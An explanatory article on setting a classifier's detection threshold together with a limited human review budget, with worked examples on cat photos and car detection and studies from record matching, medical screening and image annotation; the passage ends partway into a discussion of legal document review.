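# Choosing a classifier's decision threshold together with a human review budget

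## What a detection threshold does and how it is usually chosen

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as spam and ordinary mail. Most classifiers with two classes first give each case a score, which is higher when the case looks more likely to be positive (the class someone is searching for). They then flag every case that scores at or above a fixed number, the detection threshold. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, describes the threshold as a parameter of the decision and not of the model. Anyone can change the threshold after training and get a different set of flagged cases from the same scores.

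Sumpter (2026), in *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure*, explains thresholds with a program that looks for cats in pictures, much as photo software does when it gathers a family's cat photos into an album. Suppose the family has 1,000 photos, 100 of them show a cat, and the software gives out only five different scores. (Real software would give nearly every photo its own score, but five keep the arithmetic short.)

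| Score | Photos | Photos that show a cat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 54 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 18 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 800 | 8 |

### Counting the errors

A flagged photo that shows a cat is a true positive (TP), and a flagged photo without one is a false positive (FP), or false alarm. A cat photo that the software leaves out of the album is a false negative (FN), or miss. Everything else is a true negative. Precision is the share of flagged photos that show a cat, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the share of cat photos that the software flags, TP / (TP + FN).

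Precision and recall are each easy to raise alone. Flagging every photo gives perfect recall, and flagging only the photo the software is most confident about probably gives perfect precision. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). It is popular when positives are rare because the formula leaves out true negatives. If the family adds ten thousand beach photos and the software correctly flags none of them, accuracy (the share of all photos it gets right) climbs towards 100% while F1 stays the same.

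The example library gives these results as the threshold comes down:

| Lowest score flagged | Flagged | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 54 | 6 | 46 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.675 | 52 |
| 0.6 | 90 | 72 | 18 | 28 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.758 | 46 |
| 0.4 | 120 | 84 | 36 | 16 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.764 | 52 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 92 | 108 | 8 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.613 | 116 |
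| 0.01 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.182 | 900 |

Lowering the threshold finds more cats but also produces more false alarms, and the number of false alarms per additional cat rises. Going from 0.6 to 0.4 adds 12 cats and 18 false alarms, or 1.5 false alarms per cat. Going from 0.4 to 0.1 adds 8 cats and 72 false alarms, or 9 per cat.

The trade-off can be harsher than this in real detectors. *OpenVeil* (2026) describes a system that finds people in video datasets so that the dataset owners can obscure them before release. Its detector, Grounding DINO, found all 172 people in the test at a threshold of 0.05, but it also drew a false box on every everyday frame. At 0.2, the share of everyday frames with a false box fell to 42.3%, and the detector found 138 people. At 0.4, the share fell to 3.7%, but the detector found only 88 people, about half of them.

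### When a score is a probability

In the photo library, exactly 60% of the photos scored 0.6 show a cat, and the scores match the percentages in all the other rows too. Scores like these are calibrated, meaning you can read them as probabilities. The idea comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts that gave a 40 to 49% chance of rain, or 53% of the time, so those forecasts were a little too low.

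Calibration can be checked only over a long run of forecasts. Brom and Li (2026) explain in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that it is a property of groups of predictions and establishes nothing about any single answer. Many classifiers are not calibrated. Overconfident ones give scores too close to 0 and 1, and underconfident ones give scores too close to the middle. In both cases, a score of 0.9 can be read only as "high", not as a 90% probability.

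### Rules for a machine that works alone

With calibrated scores, a threshold of 0.5 gives the fewest errors. Flagging a photo with score *p* is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, and leaving it out is a mistake with probability *p*, so flagging is less likely to be a mistake when *p* is above 0.5. In the library, a threshold of 0.5 flags the photos in the top two rows and gives 46 errors, the lowest total in the table.

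Software often applies a default threshold automatically. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the documentation for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, describes the library's cut-off of 0.5 as hard-coded and far from ideal for most uses. The problem is that this cut-off treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

When they are not, the threshold should follow the costs. Flagging a case with score *p* has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false positive. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a false negative. The two are equal at

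threshold = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative).

The standard reference for this rule is Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). Elkan points out that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 4/5 = 0.8. If the family minds a missing cat photo four times as much as a stray one, the threshold is 1/5 = 0.2, and the software should flag the top three rows. With a false alarm counted as 1 and a miss as 4, the total is then 36 + 64 = 100, compared with 130 if the software stops one row earlier and 140 if it goes one row further.

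In medicine, these thresholds are far from 0.5. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the threshold should be based on medical consequences, not chosen to maximise a statistic. In their example, a model estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, and a threshold of 10% means accepting up to 9 unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries put the acceptable threshold between 5% and 40%, so they disagree about how to weigh unnecessary operations against missed malignant tumours.

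Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, cite an American guideline that recommends preventive treatment for breast cancer once a woman's five-year risk passes 0.017. Under the cost rule, that threshold makes sense if failing to treat a woman who will develop cancer is about 58 times as bad as treating one who won't. Dominitz and Manski found no explanation for the figure in the guideline's documentation.

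### Why the best F1 sits at half of itself

Often nobody can quantify the harm from each kind of error, so people choose the threshold that gives the highest F1. *Mathematics of Data Science* calls this a pragmatic choice in that situation. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved that when the scores are calibrated, this threshold is exactly half the best F1 the classifier can reach.

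The reason fits in a few lines. The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, is the number of flagged photos (TP + FP) plus the number of cat photos in the library (TP + FN). Now flag one more photo, with score *s*. The library holds as many cat photos as before, so the denominator grows by exactly 1. The numerator, 2TP, grows by 2 if the photo shows a cat, and therefore by 2*s* on average. Adding 2*s* to the top of a fraction and 1 to the bottom raises the fraction only if 2*s* is larger than the fraction already was. So flagging one more photo helps as long as *s* is above F1/2, and when no remaining photo meets that condition, F1 has reached its maximum. (The averaging is safe for a large collection. Lipton and colleagues get the same result by comparing F1 with and without a thin slice of scores.)

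In the library, F1 is 0.758 with the top two rows flagged. The next row scores 0.4. Twice that is 0.8, which is above the current F1, so flagging the row raises F1 to 0.764. The row after that scores 0.1. Twice that is 0.2, which is below the current F1, so flagging it would lower F1 to 0.613. The best F1 is 0.764 and the threshold is half of that, 0.382, so the 0.4 row is flagged, though it would not be at a threshold of 0.5. On real data, Lipton and colleagues assigned subject tags to biomedical articles. The tag "Humans" had a best F1 of 0.916 and a threshold of 0.458, and "Adult" had a best F1 of 0.700 and a threshold of 0.350.

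Since F1 cannot exceed 1, this threshold cannot exceed 0.5. One drawback is that it depends on the other cases in the batch. A photo scored 0.1 is flagged if it has the highest score in its batch. In a large batch where every other photo scores 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3, so the threshold is about 1/3 and the same photo is not flagged.

The rule also works badly when the classifier is poor. If the scores carry no information, flagging everything maximises F1. Something close to this happened in the tagging experiment, where Lipton and colleagues set a separate F1-maximising threshold for each tag. These thresholds assigned several very rare tags, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles.

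Maximising F1 implicitly weights misses against false alarms, but nobody chose that weighting. The cost rule would give a threshold of 0.382 if a miss were about 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm. A weaker classifier with a best F1 of 0.3 would get a threshold of 0.15, as if a miss were nearly six times as bad, even though the family's preferences about cat photos are the same in both cases.

The gap can be expensive. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) uses a well-known dataset of telephone customers to predict who is about to leave and should get a $50 offer. Missing a customer who leaves costs 24 months of payments. For a customer who pays $50 a month, that is $1,200, so the offer is worth making when the risk of leaving is above 50/1,200, or about 4%. Across the whole dataset, the cheapest threshold was between 0.04 and 0.07, five to ten times lower than the F1 threshold. Using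 it instead of the F1 threshold saved about $78,000 per 1,000 customers.

### Choosing the threshold by trial

All three formulas need calibrated scores. Without them, the usual method is to try many thresholds on cases with known answers and keep the best. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2012) showed in *Optimizing F-Measures* that for F1 this works as well in principle as having calibrated scores, if the scores rank the cases correctly and there are enough labelled examples. The same method works for other targets, such as the highest recall within a limit on false alarms.

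Labelled examples are often scarce, particularly for rare classes, so the threshold that looks best may do so only by chance. Lipton and colleagues call this a winner's curse. *OpenVeil* added a second model to check the detector's boxes and chose that model's threshold separately on each half of its test videos. The two halves, with only 86 people each, gave thresholds of 0.12 and 0.56. Brom and Li studied thresholds meant to guarantee a stated accuracy among the cases a machine decides alone. Thresholds that only met the target on the available sample broke the guarantee in 147 of 190 evaluations. At a minimum, the threshold should be chosen on cases that were not used to train the classifier.

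### Adding a reviewer with limited time

These methods, whether by formula or by trial, produce a machine-only threshold, which gives the best result when nobody corrects the output. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) uses the term "prediction-based" for thresholds that depend only on predictive performance and on outside choices such as cost ratios. Such thresholds do not change with the number of staff.

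But many classifiers do have people reviewing their output. The classifier and the reviewers form a pipeline, and whoever uses the result cares about the pipeline's final output. The reviewers' time is limited, and the time (or number of reviews) available for a given set of cases is the review budget. For example, if the family will spend ten minutes on the cat album, at five seconds a photo, they can review 120 photos.

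They could spend the ten minutes in two ways. In delete-only review, people see only the flagged cases and can only remove false ones. Here, the reviewer opens the album and removes the photos with no cat in them. With the threshold at 0.382, the album holds 120 photos, and a careful reviewer removes all 36 false alarms in the ten minutes. The reviewer can't add the 16 cats that the software missed, because they were never in the album. The threshold therefore determines both the number of photos to review (90 at a threshold of 0.5, 200 at 0.1) and the most cats the final album can contain.

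In band review, people decide every case that scores between a lower and an upper threshold. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) formalizes this method, in which the machine labels cases below the lower threshold negative and cases at or above the upper threshold positive. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.8, the software would put the 60 top-scoring photos straight into the album, leave out the 880 lowest, and show the family the 60 in the middle, half of which have a cat. The reviewer can now find missed cats as well as remove false alarms, but only inside this band. The 6 false alarms at the top go into the album unseen, and the 16 cats at the bottom are lost. A wider band would catch some of these errors but use more of the 120 looks.

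If someone will spend ten minutes correcting an album, the threshold that gives the best corrected album is often different from the one that gives the best uncorrected album. The joint threshold is the one that gives the best result after review within the budget. The problem is to choose that threshold, or the two limits of the review band, for a given classifier, review method and fixed amount of human time.

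## Why the best threshold changes when people correct the output

In delete-only review, people can correct the machine's false alarms but not its misses. F1 counts both errors equally, since each adds 1 to its denominator. So the machine-only threshold excludes some true cases to avoid false alarms that a reviewer could have removed.

The argument against a lower threshold is that review time is limited. Each extra false alarm uses up a review, and when the reviews run out, the remaining false alarms stay in the final output.

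### The recall ceiling

Suppose the reviewers have time to remove every false alarm and never delete a true case by mistake. FP is then 0. If the machine flagged a share R of the positives, TP is proportional to R and FN to 1 − R, so

final F1 = 2R / (2R + 1 − R) = 2R / (1 + R).

More review time can't raise F1 any further. With the cat album's threshold at 0.382, the software finds 84 of the 100 cats, so the corrected album's F1 can be at most 0.913. Reviewers who sometimes delete true cases will get a lower F1.

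Solving the formula for recall shows that a final F1 of F requires the machine to have a recall of at least F / (2 − F). A target of 0.90 requires a recall of 0.818, and a target of 0.95 requires 0.905. Anyone with a labelled sample can measure recall at each threshold and rule out those that fall short before any review takes place.

The ceiling can be very low at the threshold that works best without human review. *CrowdER* (2012) describes a system that pays online workers to find records describing the same thing. One test used product listings from two shops, with 1,180,452 possible pairs and 1,097 true matches. The software scored each pair by how many words the two listings shared, and workers saw only the pairs that scored above a threshold. The first four columns below are *CrowdER*'s counts, and the F1 columns are calculated from them.

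| Threshold | Pairs flagged | True matches | Recall | F1 with no review | F1 after perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 637 | 335 | 30.5% | 0.386 | 0.468 |
| 0.4 | 1,427 | 571 | 52.1% | 0.452 | 0.685 |
| 0.3 | 3,154 | 805 | 73.4% | 0.379 | 0.846 |
| 0.2 | 8,315 | 1,011 | 92.2% | 0.215 | 0.959 |
| 0.1 | 37,641 | 1,090 | 99.4% | 0.056 | 0.997 |

Of these five thresholds, 0.4 gives the software alone its best score, and flawless checking would raise that score to 0.685. At 0.2, the software alone scores less than half as well, but flawless checking would bring the score to 0.959. *CrowdER* used 0.2 and reports paying $38.10 to have three workers do each task.

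Lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 added about 25 pairs to check for each additional match. Lowering it further, to 0.1, would have found more matches but added about 371 pairs for each one. On a second dataset, of restaurants, 105 of the 106 matches scored above 0.3, and lowering the threshold to 0.2 to find the last one would have added 19,156 pairs.

The same structure occurs in medicine when patients get a second test only if the first is positive. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, give the example of latent tuberculosis, where one strategy is to offer everyone a skin test and run a laboratory test only on those who test positive. A patient whom the skin test misses never gets the laboratory test, so its accuracy can't help them. Fanshawe and colleagues note that if enough is known about how the tests perform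 together, a search can find thresholds that meet a target for the whole sequence, which is different from tuning each test separately.

### A worked example with a limited budget

The ceiling is based on people reviewing everything the classifier flags. Usually they can't, so the best threshold also depends on how much they get through.

Take a detector that has drawn 1,000 candidate boxes on street photographs, 100 of which really contain a car.

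| Score | Boxes with a car | Boxes without | Reviews per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and up | 50 | 5 | 1.1 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 20 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 12 | 24 | 3 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 8 | 40 | 6 |
| Below 0.2 | 10 | 821 | 83 |

(These scores are not calibrated. Only a third of the boxes scored 0.4 to 0.6 contain a car.)

The reviewers make no mistakes. They start with the lowest-scoring flagged box and work upwards, and any box they don't reach stays in the output. If the budget runs out partway through a row, the calculation uses the average result, so 30 reviews in the 0.4 to 0.6 row remove 20 of its 24 false boxes. The final F1 is then:

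| Threshold | Boxes flagged | No review | 30 reviews | 120 reviews | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 55 | 0.645 | 0.657 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.6 | 85 | 0.757 | 0.800 | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| 0.4 | 121 | 0.742 | 0.816 | 0.901 | 0.901 |
| 0.2 | 169 | 0.669 | 0.738 | 0.926 | 0.947 |

With no review, the best threshold is 0.6. This agrees with the half-of-F1 rule, because the next row down is only 33% cars, which is below half of 0.757 (0.378). The best threshold falls to 0.4 with 30 reviews and to 0.2 with 120.

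A team that kept the machine-only threshold of 0.6 would have only 85 boxes to review. With a budget of 120 reviews, it would leave 35 unused and still miss 30 cars.

Without reviewers, flagging the 0.4 to 0.6 row adds 12 cars and 24 false boxes, which is slightly worse than not flagging it. If reviewers check the whole row, they remove the false boxes and keep the 12 cars. The best threshold changes because flagging the row now takes 36 reviews, or three per car, instead of adding two false boxes per car.

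With the threshold at 0.4, however, a budget of 30 reviews goes entirely to the new row, so the 15 false boxes above it stay in the output. At 0.6, the same 30 reviews would have removed 10 of them. For a very small budget, removing false boxes matters more than finding the extra cars, so 0.6 remains the best of these thresholds up to 15 reviews. The best threshold is 0.4 for 16 to 90 reviews and 0.2 for 91 or more. Flagging all 1,000 boxes would not be worthwhile until the budget reached 927, because the last 10 cars are scattered among 831 boxes.

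Ten minutes is just enough time for the family to check all 120 photos in the cat album at the machine-only threshold, which gives an F1 of 0.913. If they lower the threshold to 0.1, the album grows to 200 photos, and checking the 120 with the lowest scores gives an F1 of 0.893. The machine-only threshold is therefore still the right one for ten minutes of review. With eleven minutes, they could check 132 photos, and the lower threshold would be very slightly better.

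### The threshold can also go up

When people can check everything the classifier flags at any of the thresholds under consideration, recall alone decides the result, which favors a lower threshold. At smaller budgets, adding more review does not always lower the best threshold.

Suppose there are again 100 true cases. A high threshold flags 100 cases, 50 of them true. A lower threshold flags 150 more, 40 of them true. With no review, the lower threshold is slightly better, with an F1 of 0.514 against 0.500. If reviewers can check 100 cases, they check everything flagged at the high threshold and raise its F1 to 0.667. At the lower threshold, they remove about 73 false alarms, leaving 87, and F1 is 0.651. The high threshold is now better, and remains so until the budget is large enough to remove enough of the lower threshold's false alarms. With 250 reviews, the lower threshold reaches 0.947.

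The 150 doubtful cases just above the lower threshold cause the problem. Flagging them was barely worthwhile to begin with, and 100 reviews are too few to cover them all. When many similar scores fall near the machine-only threshold, it is therefore worth calculating the result at the actual review budget before lowering the threshold.

### Why the order of review matters

The car example assumed that reviewers start with the lowest-scoring boxes. If they review the flagged boxes in random order instead, 120 reviews give an F1 of 0.900 at a threshold of 0.4 and only 0.845 at 0.2. The best threshold is now 0.4, although the detector, reviewers and budget haven't changed. With 30 reviews in random order, a threshold of 0.6 does slightly better than 0.4 (0.779 against 0.776), so random order favours a higher threshold there too.

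Reviewing a box that contains a car takes time and changes nothing. Reviewers who work in random order spend many of their reviews on high-scoring boxes, nearly all of which are correct. At a threshold of 0.2, 120 random reviews leave about 23 false boxes in the output, while reviewing the 120 lowest-scoring boxes leaves between 4 and 5. A low threshold produces many false alarms, so it works well only if reviewers can get to them quickly.

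Reviewing the lowest-scoring detections first also makes delete-only review equivalent to band review. The detection threshold is the band's lower limit, and the upper limit is the score reviewers have reached when time runs out. The recall ceiling applies to both. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* counts every true case below the lower limit as a miss. It assumes perfect reviewers, so the number of true cases in the final output depends only on the lower limit, and moving the upper limit changes only how many false alarms remain.

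### The car-detection experiment

The earliest experiment to vary both the threshold and the human time budget appears to be in *On Optimizing Human-Machine Task Assignments*, a two-page paper by Veit, Wilber and colleagues (2015). They studied ready-made detectors that users can't rebuild, so people can only correct the output.

Veit and colleagues used UIUC-Cars, a standard collection of street photographs whose two test sets contain 339 cars. Their detector was a support vector machine (a method that learns a boundary between two classes) that used gradient features, which describe the directions of edges in an image. It drew boxes around possible cars, and people removed the false ones. The researchers varied the time budget by showing people a larger or smaller share of the boxes.

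The first experiment compared two orders of review. With the detection threshold at 0.5, the detector's F1 was 0.80 before review. Reviewers who saw the least confident boxes first needed 62.9% less time to raise F1 to 0.90 than reviewers who saw the boxes in random order.

Ideally, people would see only the false boxes. But as Veit and colleagues point out, anyone who could identify those boxes in advance could use that knowledge to fix the detector. The detector's score is a rough substitute for knowing which boxes are false, and it worked well here because the mistakes were concentrated among the boxes just above the threshold.

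The 62.9% saving applies to one threshold and one target, and the saving can be much smaller for others. In the constructed car example, with the threshold at 0.4, reaching an F1 of 0.85 takes 49 reviews from the bottom or 88 in random order, a saving of 44%. Reaching 0.90 takes 119 or 121. The highest F1 possible at that threshold is 0.901, so reviewers have to look at almost everything to reach 0.90, and the order hardly matters.

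In a later study of parking-space detection, improvement also slowed as F1 approached 100%. *Parking Space Ground Truth Test Automation by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested progressively higher confidence limits, with people labelling the detections that fell below each limit. The average F1 was 79.2% with no human labelling and reached 90% with 7.7 minutes of labelling, about 29% of the time needed to label everything. Raising it from 90% to 100% took roughly another 16 minutes. These times are estimates based on an average time per label.

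In their second experiment, Veit and colleagues varied the detection threshold and measured the final F1 at each time budget. The threshold that gave the best result with no human time was no longer the best once people had time to correct the output. As the budget grew, the best threshold was one that made the detector's own output less accurate. The experiment shows the same pattern as the constructed example, but with a real detector.

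The direction of the result follows from arithmetic, so a better detector probably wouldn't reverse it when the review budget is large. The size of the effect is less certain, because the experiment used one small dataset, which earlier detectors had already nearly solved, and a type of detector that was old even in 2015. Veit and colleagues also don't report how many reviewers there were, how long each box took them or how often they were wrong, and they don't model reviewer error.

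The paper also describes the curve through the best threshold at each budget as an upper bound, because it assumes the user knows the best threshold in advance. A user who has to choose from a small labelled sample will sometimes choose badly and do worse. The paper is therefore good evidence that the joint threshold differs from the machine-only one, but it doesn't reliably show how much F1 anyone else would gain by switching.

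### Starting low when reviewers can also add cases

Some tools let people add missed cases as well as delete false ones. In principle, this removes the ceiling on recall, but a low threshold can still make sense because finding and marking a missed case usually takes longer than deleting a false one.

Spinky, a free toolbox for sleep researchers, is an example. It searches recordings of brain activity for spindles and K-complexes, brief events that are tedious to mark by hand. In *Meet Spinky*, Lajnef, O'Reilly and colleagues (2017) recommend that an expert first mark a sample (about ten minutes per night of sleep is enough), which the software then uses to set its threshold. They also offer a "pragmatic" alternative, which is to run the detector with a relatively low threshold, so that it catches all or most events, and then delete the false ones by hand.

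Lajnef and colleagues think this could be especially useful for noisy recordings, or for data from several centres with different equipment. They acknowledge that it takes more time, but they didn't measure how much, and they don't say how low the threshold should be. Spinky's correction screen also lets users add missed events, but users have to search the unmarked parts of the recording to find them, whereas false events are already marked.

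In *Interactive Object Detection* (2012), Yao, Gall and colleagues measured this difference in effort by asking 14 people to correct the boxes around pedestrians in 24 frames of surveillance video. Removing a false box took 0.78 seconds on average, and adding a missing one took 1.69 seconds. Yao and colleagues then set the detection threshold to minimise total correction time. Using the measured times instead of treating both corrections as equally slow lowered the threshold from 1.11 to 1.06 on the detector's own scale.

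If the scores had been probabilities, the cost rule would give a threshold of 0.78 / (0.78 + 1.69), or about 0.32, instead of 0.5. Unlike in the fixed-budget problem, Yao and colleagues assumed that people would correct every error, so the finished annotations are equally good at every threshold, and the threshold affects only how long the work takes.

*Adapting Frozen Promptable Segmenters to User-Defined Taxonomies via Few-Shot Proposal Learning* (Islam and Miller, 2026) takes the same approach further in an image-labelling tool. An optional setting gives each class of object its own threshold, chosen to minimise the annotator's work instead of maximising F1. The paper treats accepting, relabelling and deleting a proposed outline as the same small amount of work, since each takes a look and at most one click. Drawing a missed object from scratch takes much more work.

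A simplified version of their rule is easy to work out. If the software shows a proposal, the annotator spends one check on it whether it is right or wrong. If the software hides it, the annotator has to draw the object whenever the proposal would have been right. Showing it therefore saves work when its chance of being right is greater than the cost of a check divided by the cost of a drawing. If a check takes a tenth as long as a drawing, the software should show every proposal with more than a 10% chance of being right. (This leaves out correct proposals whose outlines need repair.)

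The software can also drop a class if correcting its proposals takes more work than drawing those objects by hand. So on the images used to set the thresholds, the chosen thresholds can never require more work than drawing everything by hand. Islam and Miller found that this was still true in 221 of 231 tests on other images.

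## Setting up the problem and measuring what review costs

In the car example, the best threshold changed with the number and order of reviews. In tools like Spinky, it also depends on whether people can add missed cases. Anyone choosing a threshold together with a review budget therefore has to decide how review will work before calculating anything.

### What to decide first

The first step is to establish what the reviewers see. They may see only the flagged cases, only the cases in a review band, or whole photographs and recordings, including the parts where the classifier detected nothing.

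What reviewers see and the tools they use limit which errors they can fix. Liu, Gargesha and colleagues (2021), in *Quantitative analysis of metastatic breast cancer in mice using deep learning*, looked for small tumours in images of whole mice. They built a program that removes a false detection with one click, but their reader needed a different program to add a missed tumour.

The next step is to choose a measure of success for the final output, because the arrangement that saves the most money may not be the best for patients. In *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025) modelled breast screening in which an AI risk score decides how many radiologists read each mammogram. In one scenario, AI alone handled the lower scores and one radiologist read the rest. This saved €29,376 in screening costs, but the health gained fell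 from 10.8 to 5.2 quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by how healthy they are). Using AI and one radiologist for everyone saved only €8,439, but the health gained was 8.8 quality-adjusted life years.

The last choice is whether the budget counts cases, minutes or money. In *An economic scenario analysis of implementing artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, Moger, Nardin and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI would cut the number of mammograms radiologists read by 30 to 50%. Whether it was worth the money depended on the software's price. At an extra €3 per examination, AI was unlikely to be cost-effective, while at €1 the costs were similar to those of standard practice.

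A budget in minutes should include the work that review creates for others. In Norway, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimated that this takes 6.5 years of full-time work annually, and that replacing one reader with AI would save about 3.3 of those years, or 4.5% of the radiologists' total workload. But calling a woman back for more tests takes a radiologist about an hour. If the share of women called back rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, this would add 4.6 years of work, more than AI had saved. This increase is hypothetical, and Hovda and colleagues cite trials that found no increase or only a modest one.

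### Why minutes and cases differ

The Norwegian screening database holds about 440,000 timed readings. The median time was 25 seconds, but the mean was 41 because a minority took much longer. A budget should use the mean, since total time is the number of readings multiplied by the mean. For 1,000 readings, that comes to more than 11 hours, while using the median would give only 7.

Logs also need cleaning. Some readings had a recorded time of zero, and the longest lasted 4 hours and 47 minutes. Hovda and colleagues dropped readings of more than ten minutes, assuming that the radiologist had been interrupted or forgotten to log out. Dropping this 0.6% of readings lowered the mean from 48 seconds to 41. For planning, they rounded the mean up to a minute, partly because some of the work happens outside the logged time.

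A review band sends people the doubtful cases, which usually take longer to review. In *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), McEwen, Zhang and Stowell note that an expert can confirm a clear animal call in seconds, while an ambiguous one may need extensive analysis. The average review time for ordinary cases will therefore underestimate the time needed for cases near a threshold.

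Reviewers can also spend different amounts of time on true and false cases, and which kind takes longer varies. *A study on the value of computer-assisted assessment for SPECT/CT-scans* (2016) cites earlier work on bowel scans in which checking and correcting a false detection often took longer than confirming a true one. In legal work, relevant documents may take longer, because a reviewer can reject an irrelevant email from its subject line but may have to read a relevant one in full.

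Total review time rises with the number of people who judge each case. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) asked people whether boxes in street photographs contained a pedestrian. One yes-or-no answer took about 3.4 seconds, but they collected eleven answers per box, which took 37.87 seconds in total. That was only about six seconds less than the 44.11 seconds needed to draw a new box.

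Published times often combine different actions. *Faster Bounding Box Annotation for Object Detection in Indoor Scenes* (Adhikari, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2018) reports 10.15 seconds to draw a box from scratch and 5.20 seconds for an average correction, which could be an addition or a removal. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports 6.29 to 11.59 seconds per box without separating drawing, adjusting and accepting. Such averages are of little use for choosing a threshold. With a lower threshold, reviewers add fewer boxes and remove more, so the two actions need separate times.

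Adhikari and colleagues calculate the number of removals as the number of detections times (1 − precision), and the number of additions as the number of real objects times (1 − recall). They used these formulas to decide what share of the images to label by hand before training a detector to propose boxes for the rest. The best share was 6% when they counted operations but 4% when they counted time, because drawing a box at the start took longer than making a later correction.

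### Searching for missed cases

In the mouse study, finding missed tumours meant searching the whole animal, so Liu and colleagues chose a threshold with a recall of 0.90. On one test mouse, this threshold resulted in 23 missed tumours and 178 apparent false alarms.

An expert removed 78 of the false alarms within an hour, or at most 46 seconds each. The other 100 were real tumours that the original hand labelling had missed. Adding the 23 tumours that the classifier had missed took up to another hour, or at most 157 seconds each. This second figure probably understates how long searching usually takes, because the reader was told to concentrate on areas connected to the gall bladder and gut. Another 12 of the missed tumours were easy to spot because they were in badly damaged adrenal glands. Those in the brain and lungs took longer.

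At a recall of 0.95 instead of 0.90, the classifier would have found 11 more tumours and raised 167 more apparent false alarms. At the rates above, removing the false alarms would take just over two hours, while finding the extra tumours automatically would save about half an hour of searching. The comparison is rough, since many of the "false" alarms might again be real tumours, but it supports choosing 0.90 over 0.95.

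*CellBoost* (Qian, Friedman and colleagues, 2024) seems at first to show the opposite. Its system detects marked nerve cells in images of mouse brains. Checking 500 of the system's suggestions took 108 minutes on average, or 13 seconds per cell. Searching five brain sections without the computer's help took 35 minutes, or 5.4 seconds per cell.

Part of the explanation is that half of the 500 suggestions were cells the detector was unsure about, while the sections contained plenty of easy ones. Also, 5.4 seconds is the time per cell of any kind, but someone correcting the detector's output needs only the cells it missed, about 8% of the total. If searching the sections for those takes just as long, each missed cell takes 5.4 / 0.08, or about 67 seconds, to find, which is five times as long as checking a suggestion.

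The average time to find a missed case depends on how many there are. If a lower threshold halves the number of misses, each remaining one takes about twice as long to find. When people have to search every image anyway, the total search time is the same at every threshold. That time still counts against the review budget, but only the time spent marking missed cases affects the choice of threshold.

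### A fixed budget and a price per review

The same problem takes two forms. Some teams have a fixed number of review hours, while others can pay for as much review as they want.

Suppose the family wants to remove as many stray photos as possible from the cat album, with the threshold at 0.382. Checking a photo removes 0.6 strays on average if its score is 0.4, 0.4 if its score is 0.6, and 0.1 if its score is 0.9. The family can check 60 photos in five minutes, so they check the two lower-scoring groups and remove 30 strays.

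Now suppose they have no time limit but think a check is worthwhile only if it removes at least 0.2 strays on average. They check the same 60 photos. Any minimum between 0.1 and 0.4 gives this result, and with many different scores that range shrinks to a single value. The minimum that matches a budget is the average number of strays removed by the last check the budget allows. If there is time for every useful check, the minimum is zero.

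*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proved a version of this for classifiers that can decline to decide a case. In one formulation, each case the machine declines has a fixed cost, and in another, the machine must decide at least a given share of cases. The same kind of rule solves both, with the machine declining when its expected error is above a cut-off.

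With 45 reviews, the family would check all 30 photos scored 0.4 and half of those scored 0.6, but a price doesn't determine which half because those photos are tied. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) gives an extreme example in which every case is equally worth reviewing. The rule based on price alone then sends nothing to people, and sending a random share of cases does better. Franc and colleagues also choose at random among cases exactly at the cut-off.

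If reviews take different amounts of time, the price applies to each minute. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) shows that, apart from any required minimum number of cases, a case should be taken when its value exceeds the price times its cost. A 20-second check that removes 0.6 strays on average removes 1.8 per minute. A 5-second check that removes 0.4 on average removes 4.8 per minute, so it should come first.

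Franc and colleagues note that errors and reviews can be hard to weigh against each other when they have different units, such as missed tumours and minutes. A fixed budget avoids this problem, but it is still worth working out the trade-off the budget implies, to check whether the budget is sensible. The family's first five minutes of review remove 30 strays and another five would remove only 6, so they may decide to stop after the first five.

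When F1 is the measure, the value of removing an error depends on the F1 already reached, so that value has to be recalculated for each budget.

### When relative costs change the workflow

In a lawsuit, lawyers may have to find 80% of the relevant documents in a large collection. They label some documents, and a model learns from the labels and ranks the rest. In a one-phase workflow, every document they review until they reach the target also trains the model. In a two-phase workflow, training stops earlier, and reviewers work down the model's final ranking.

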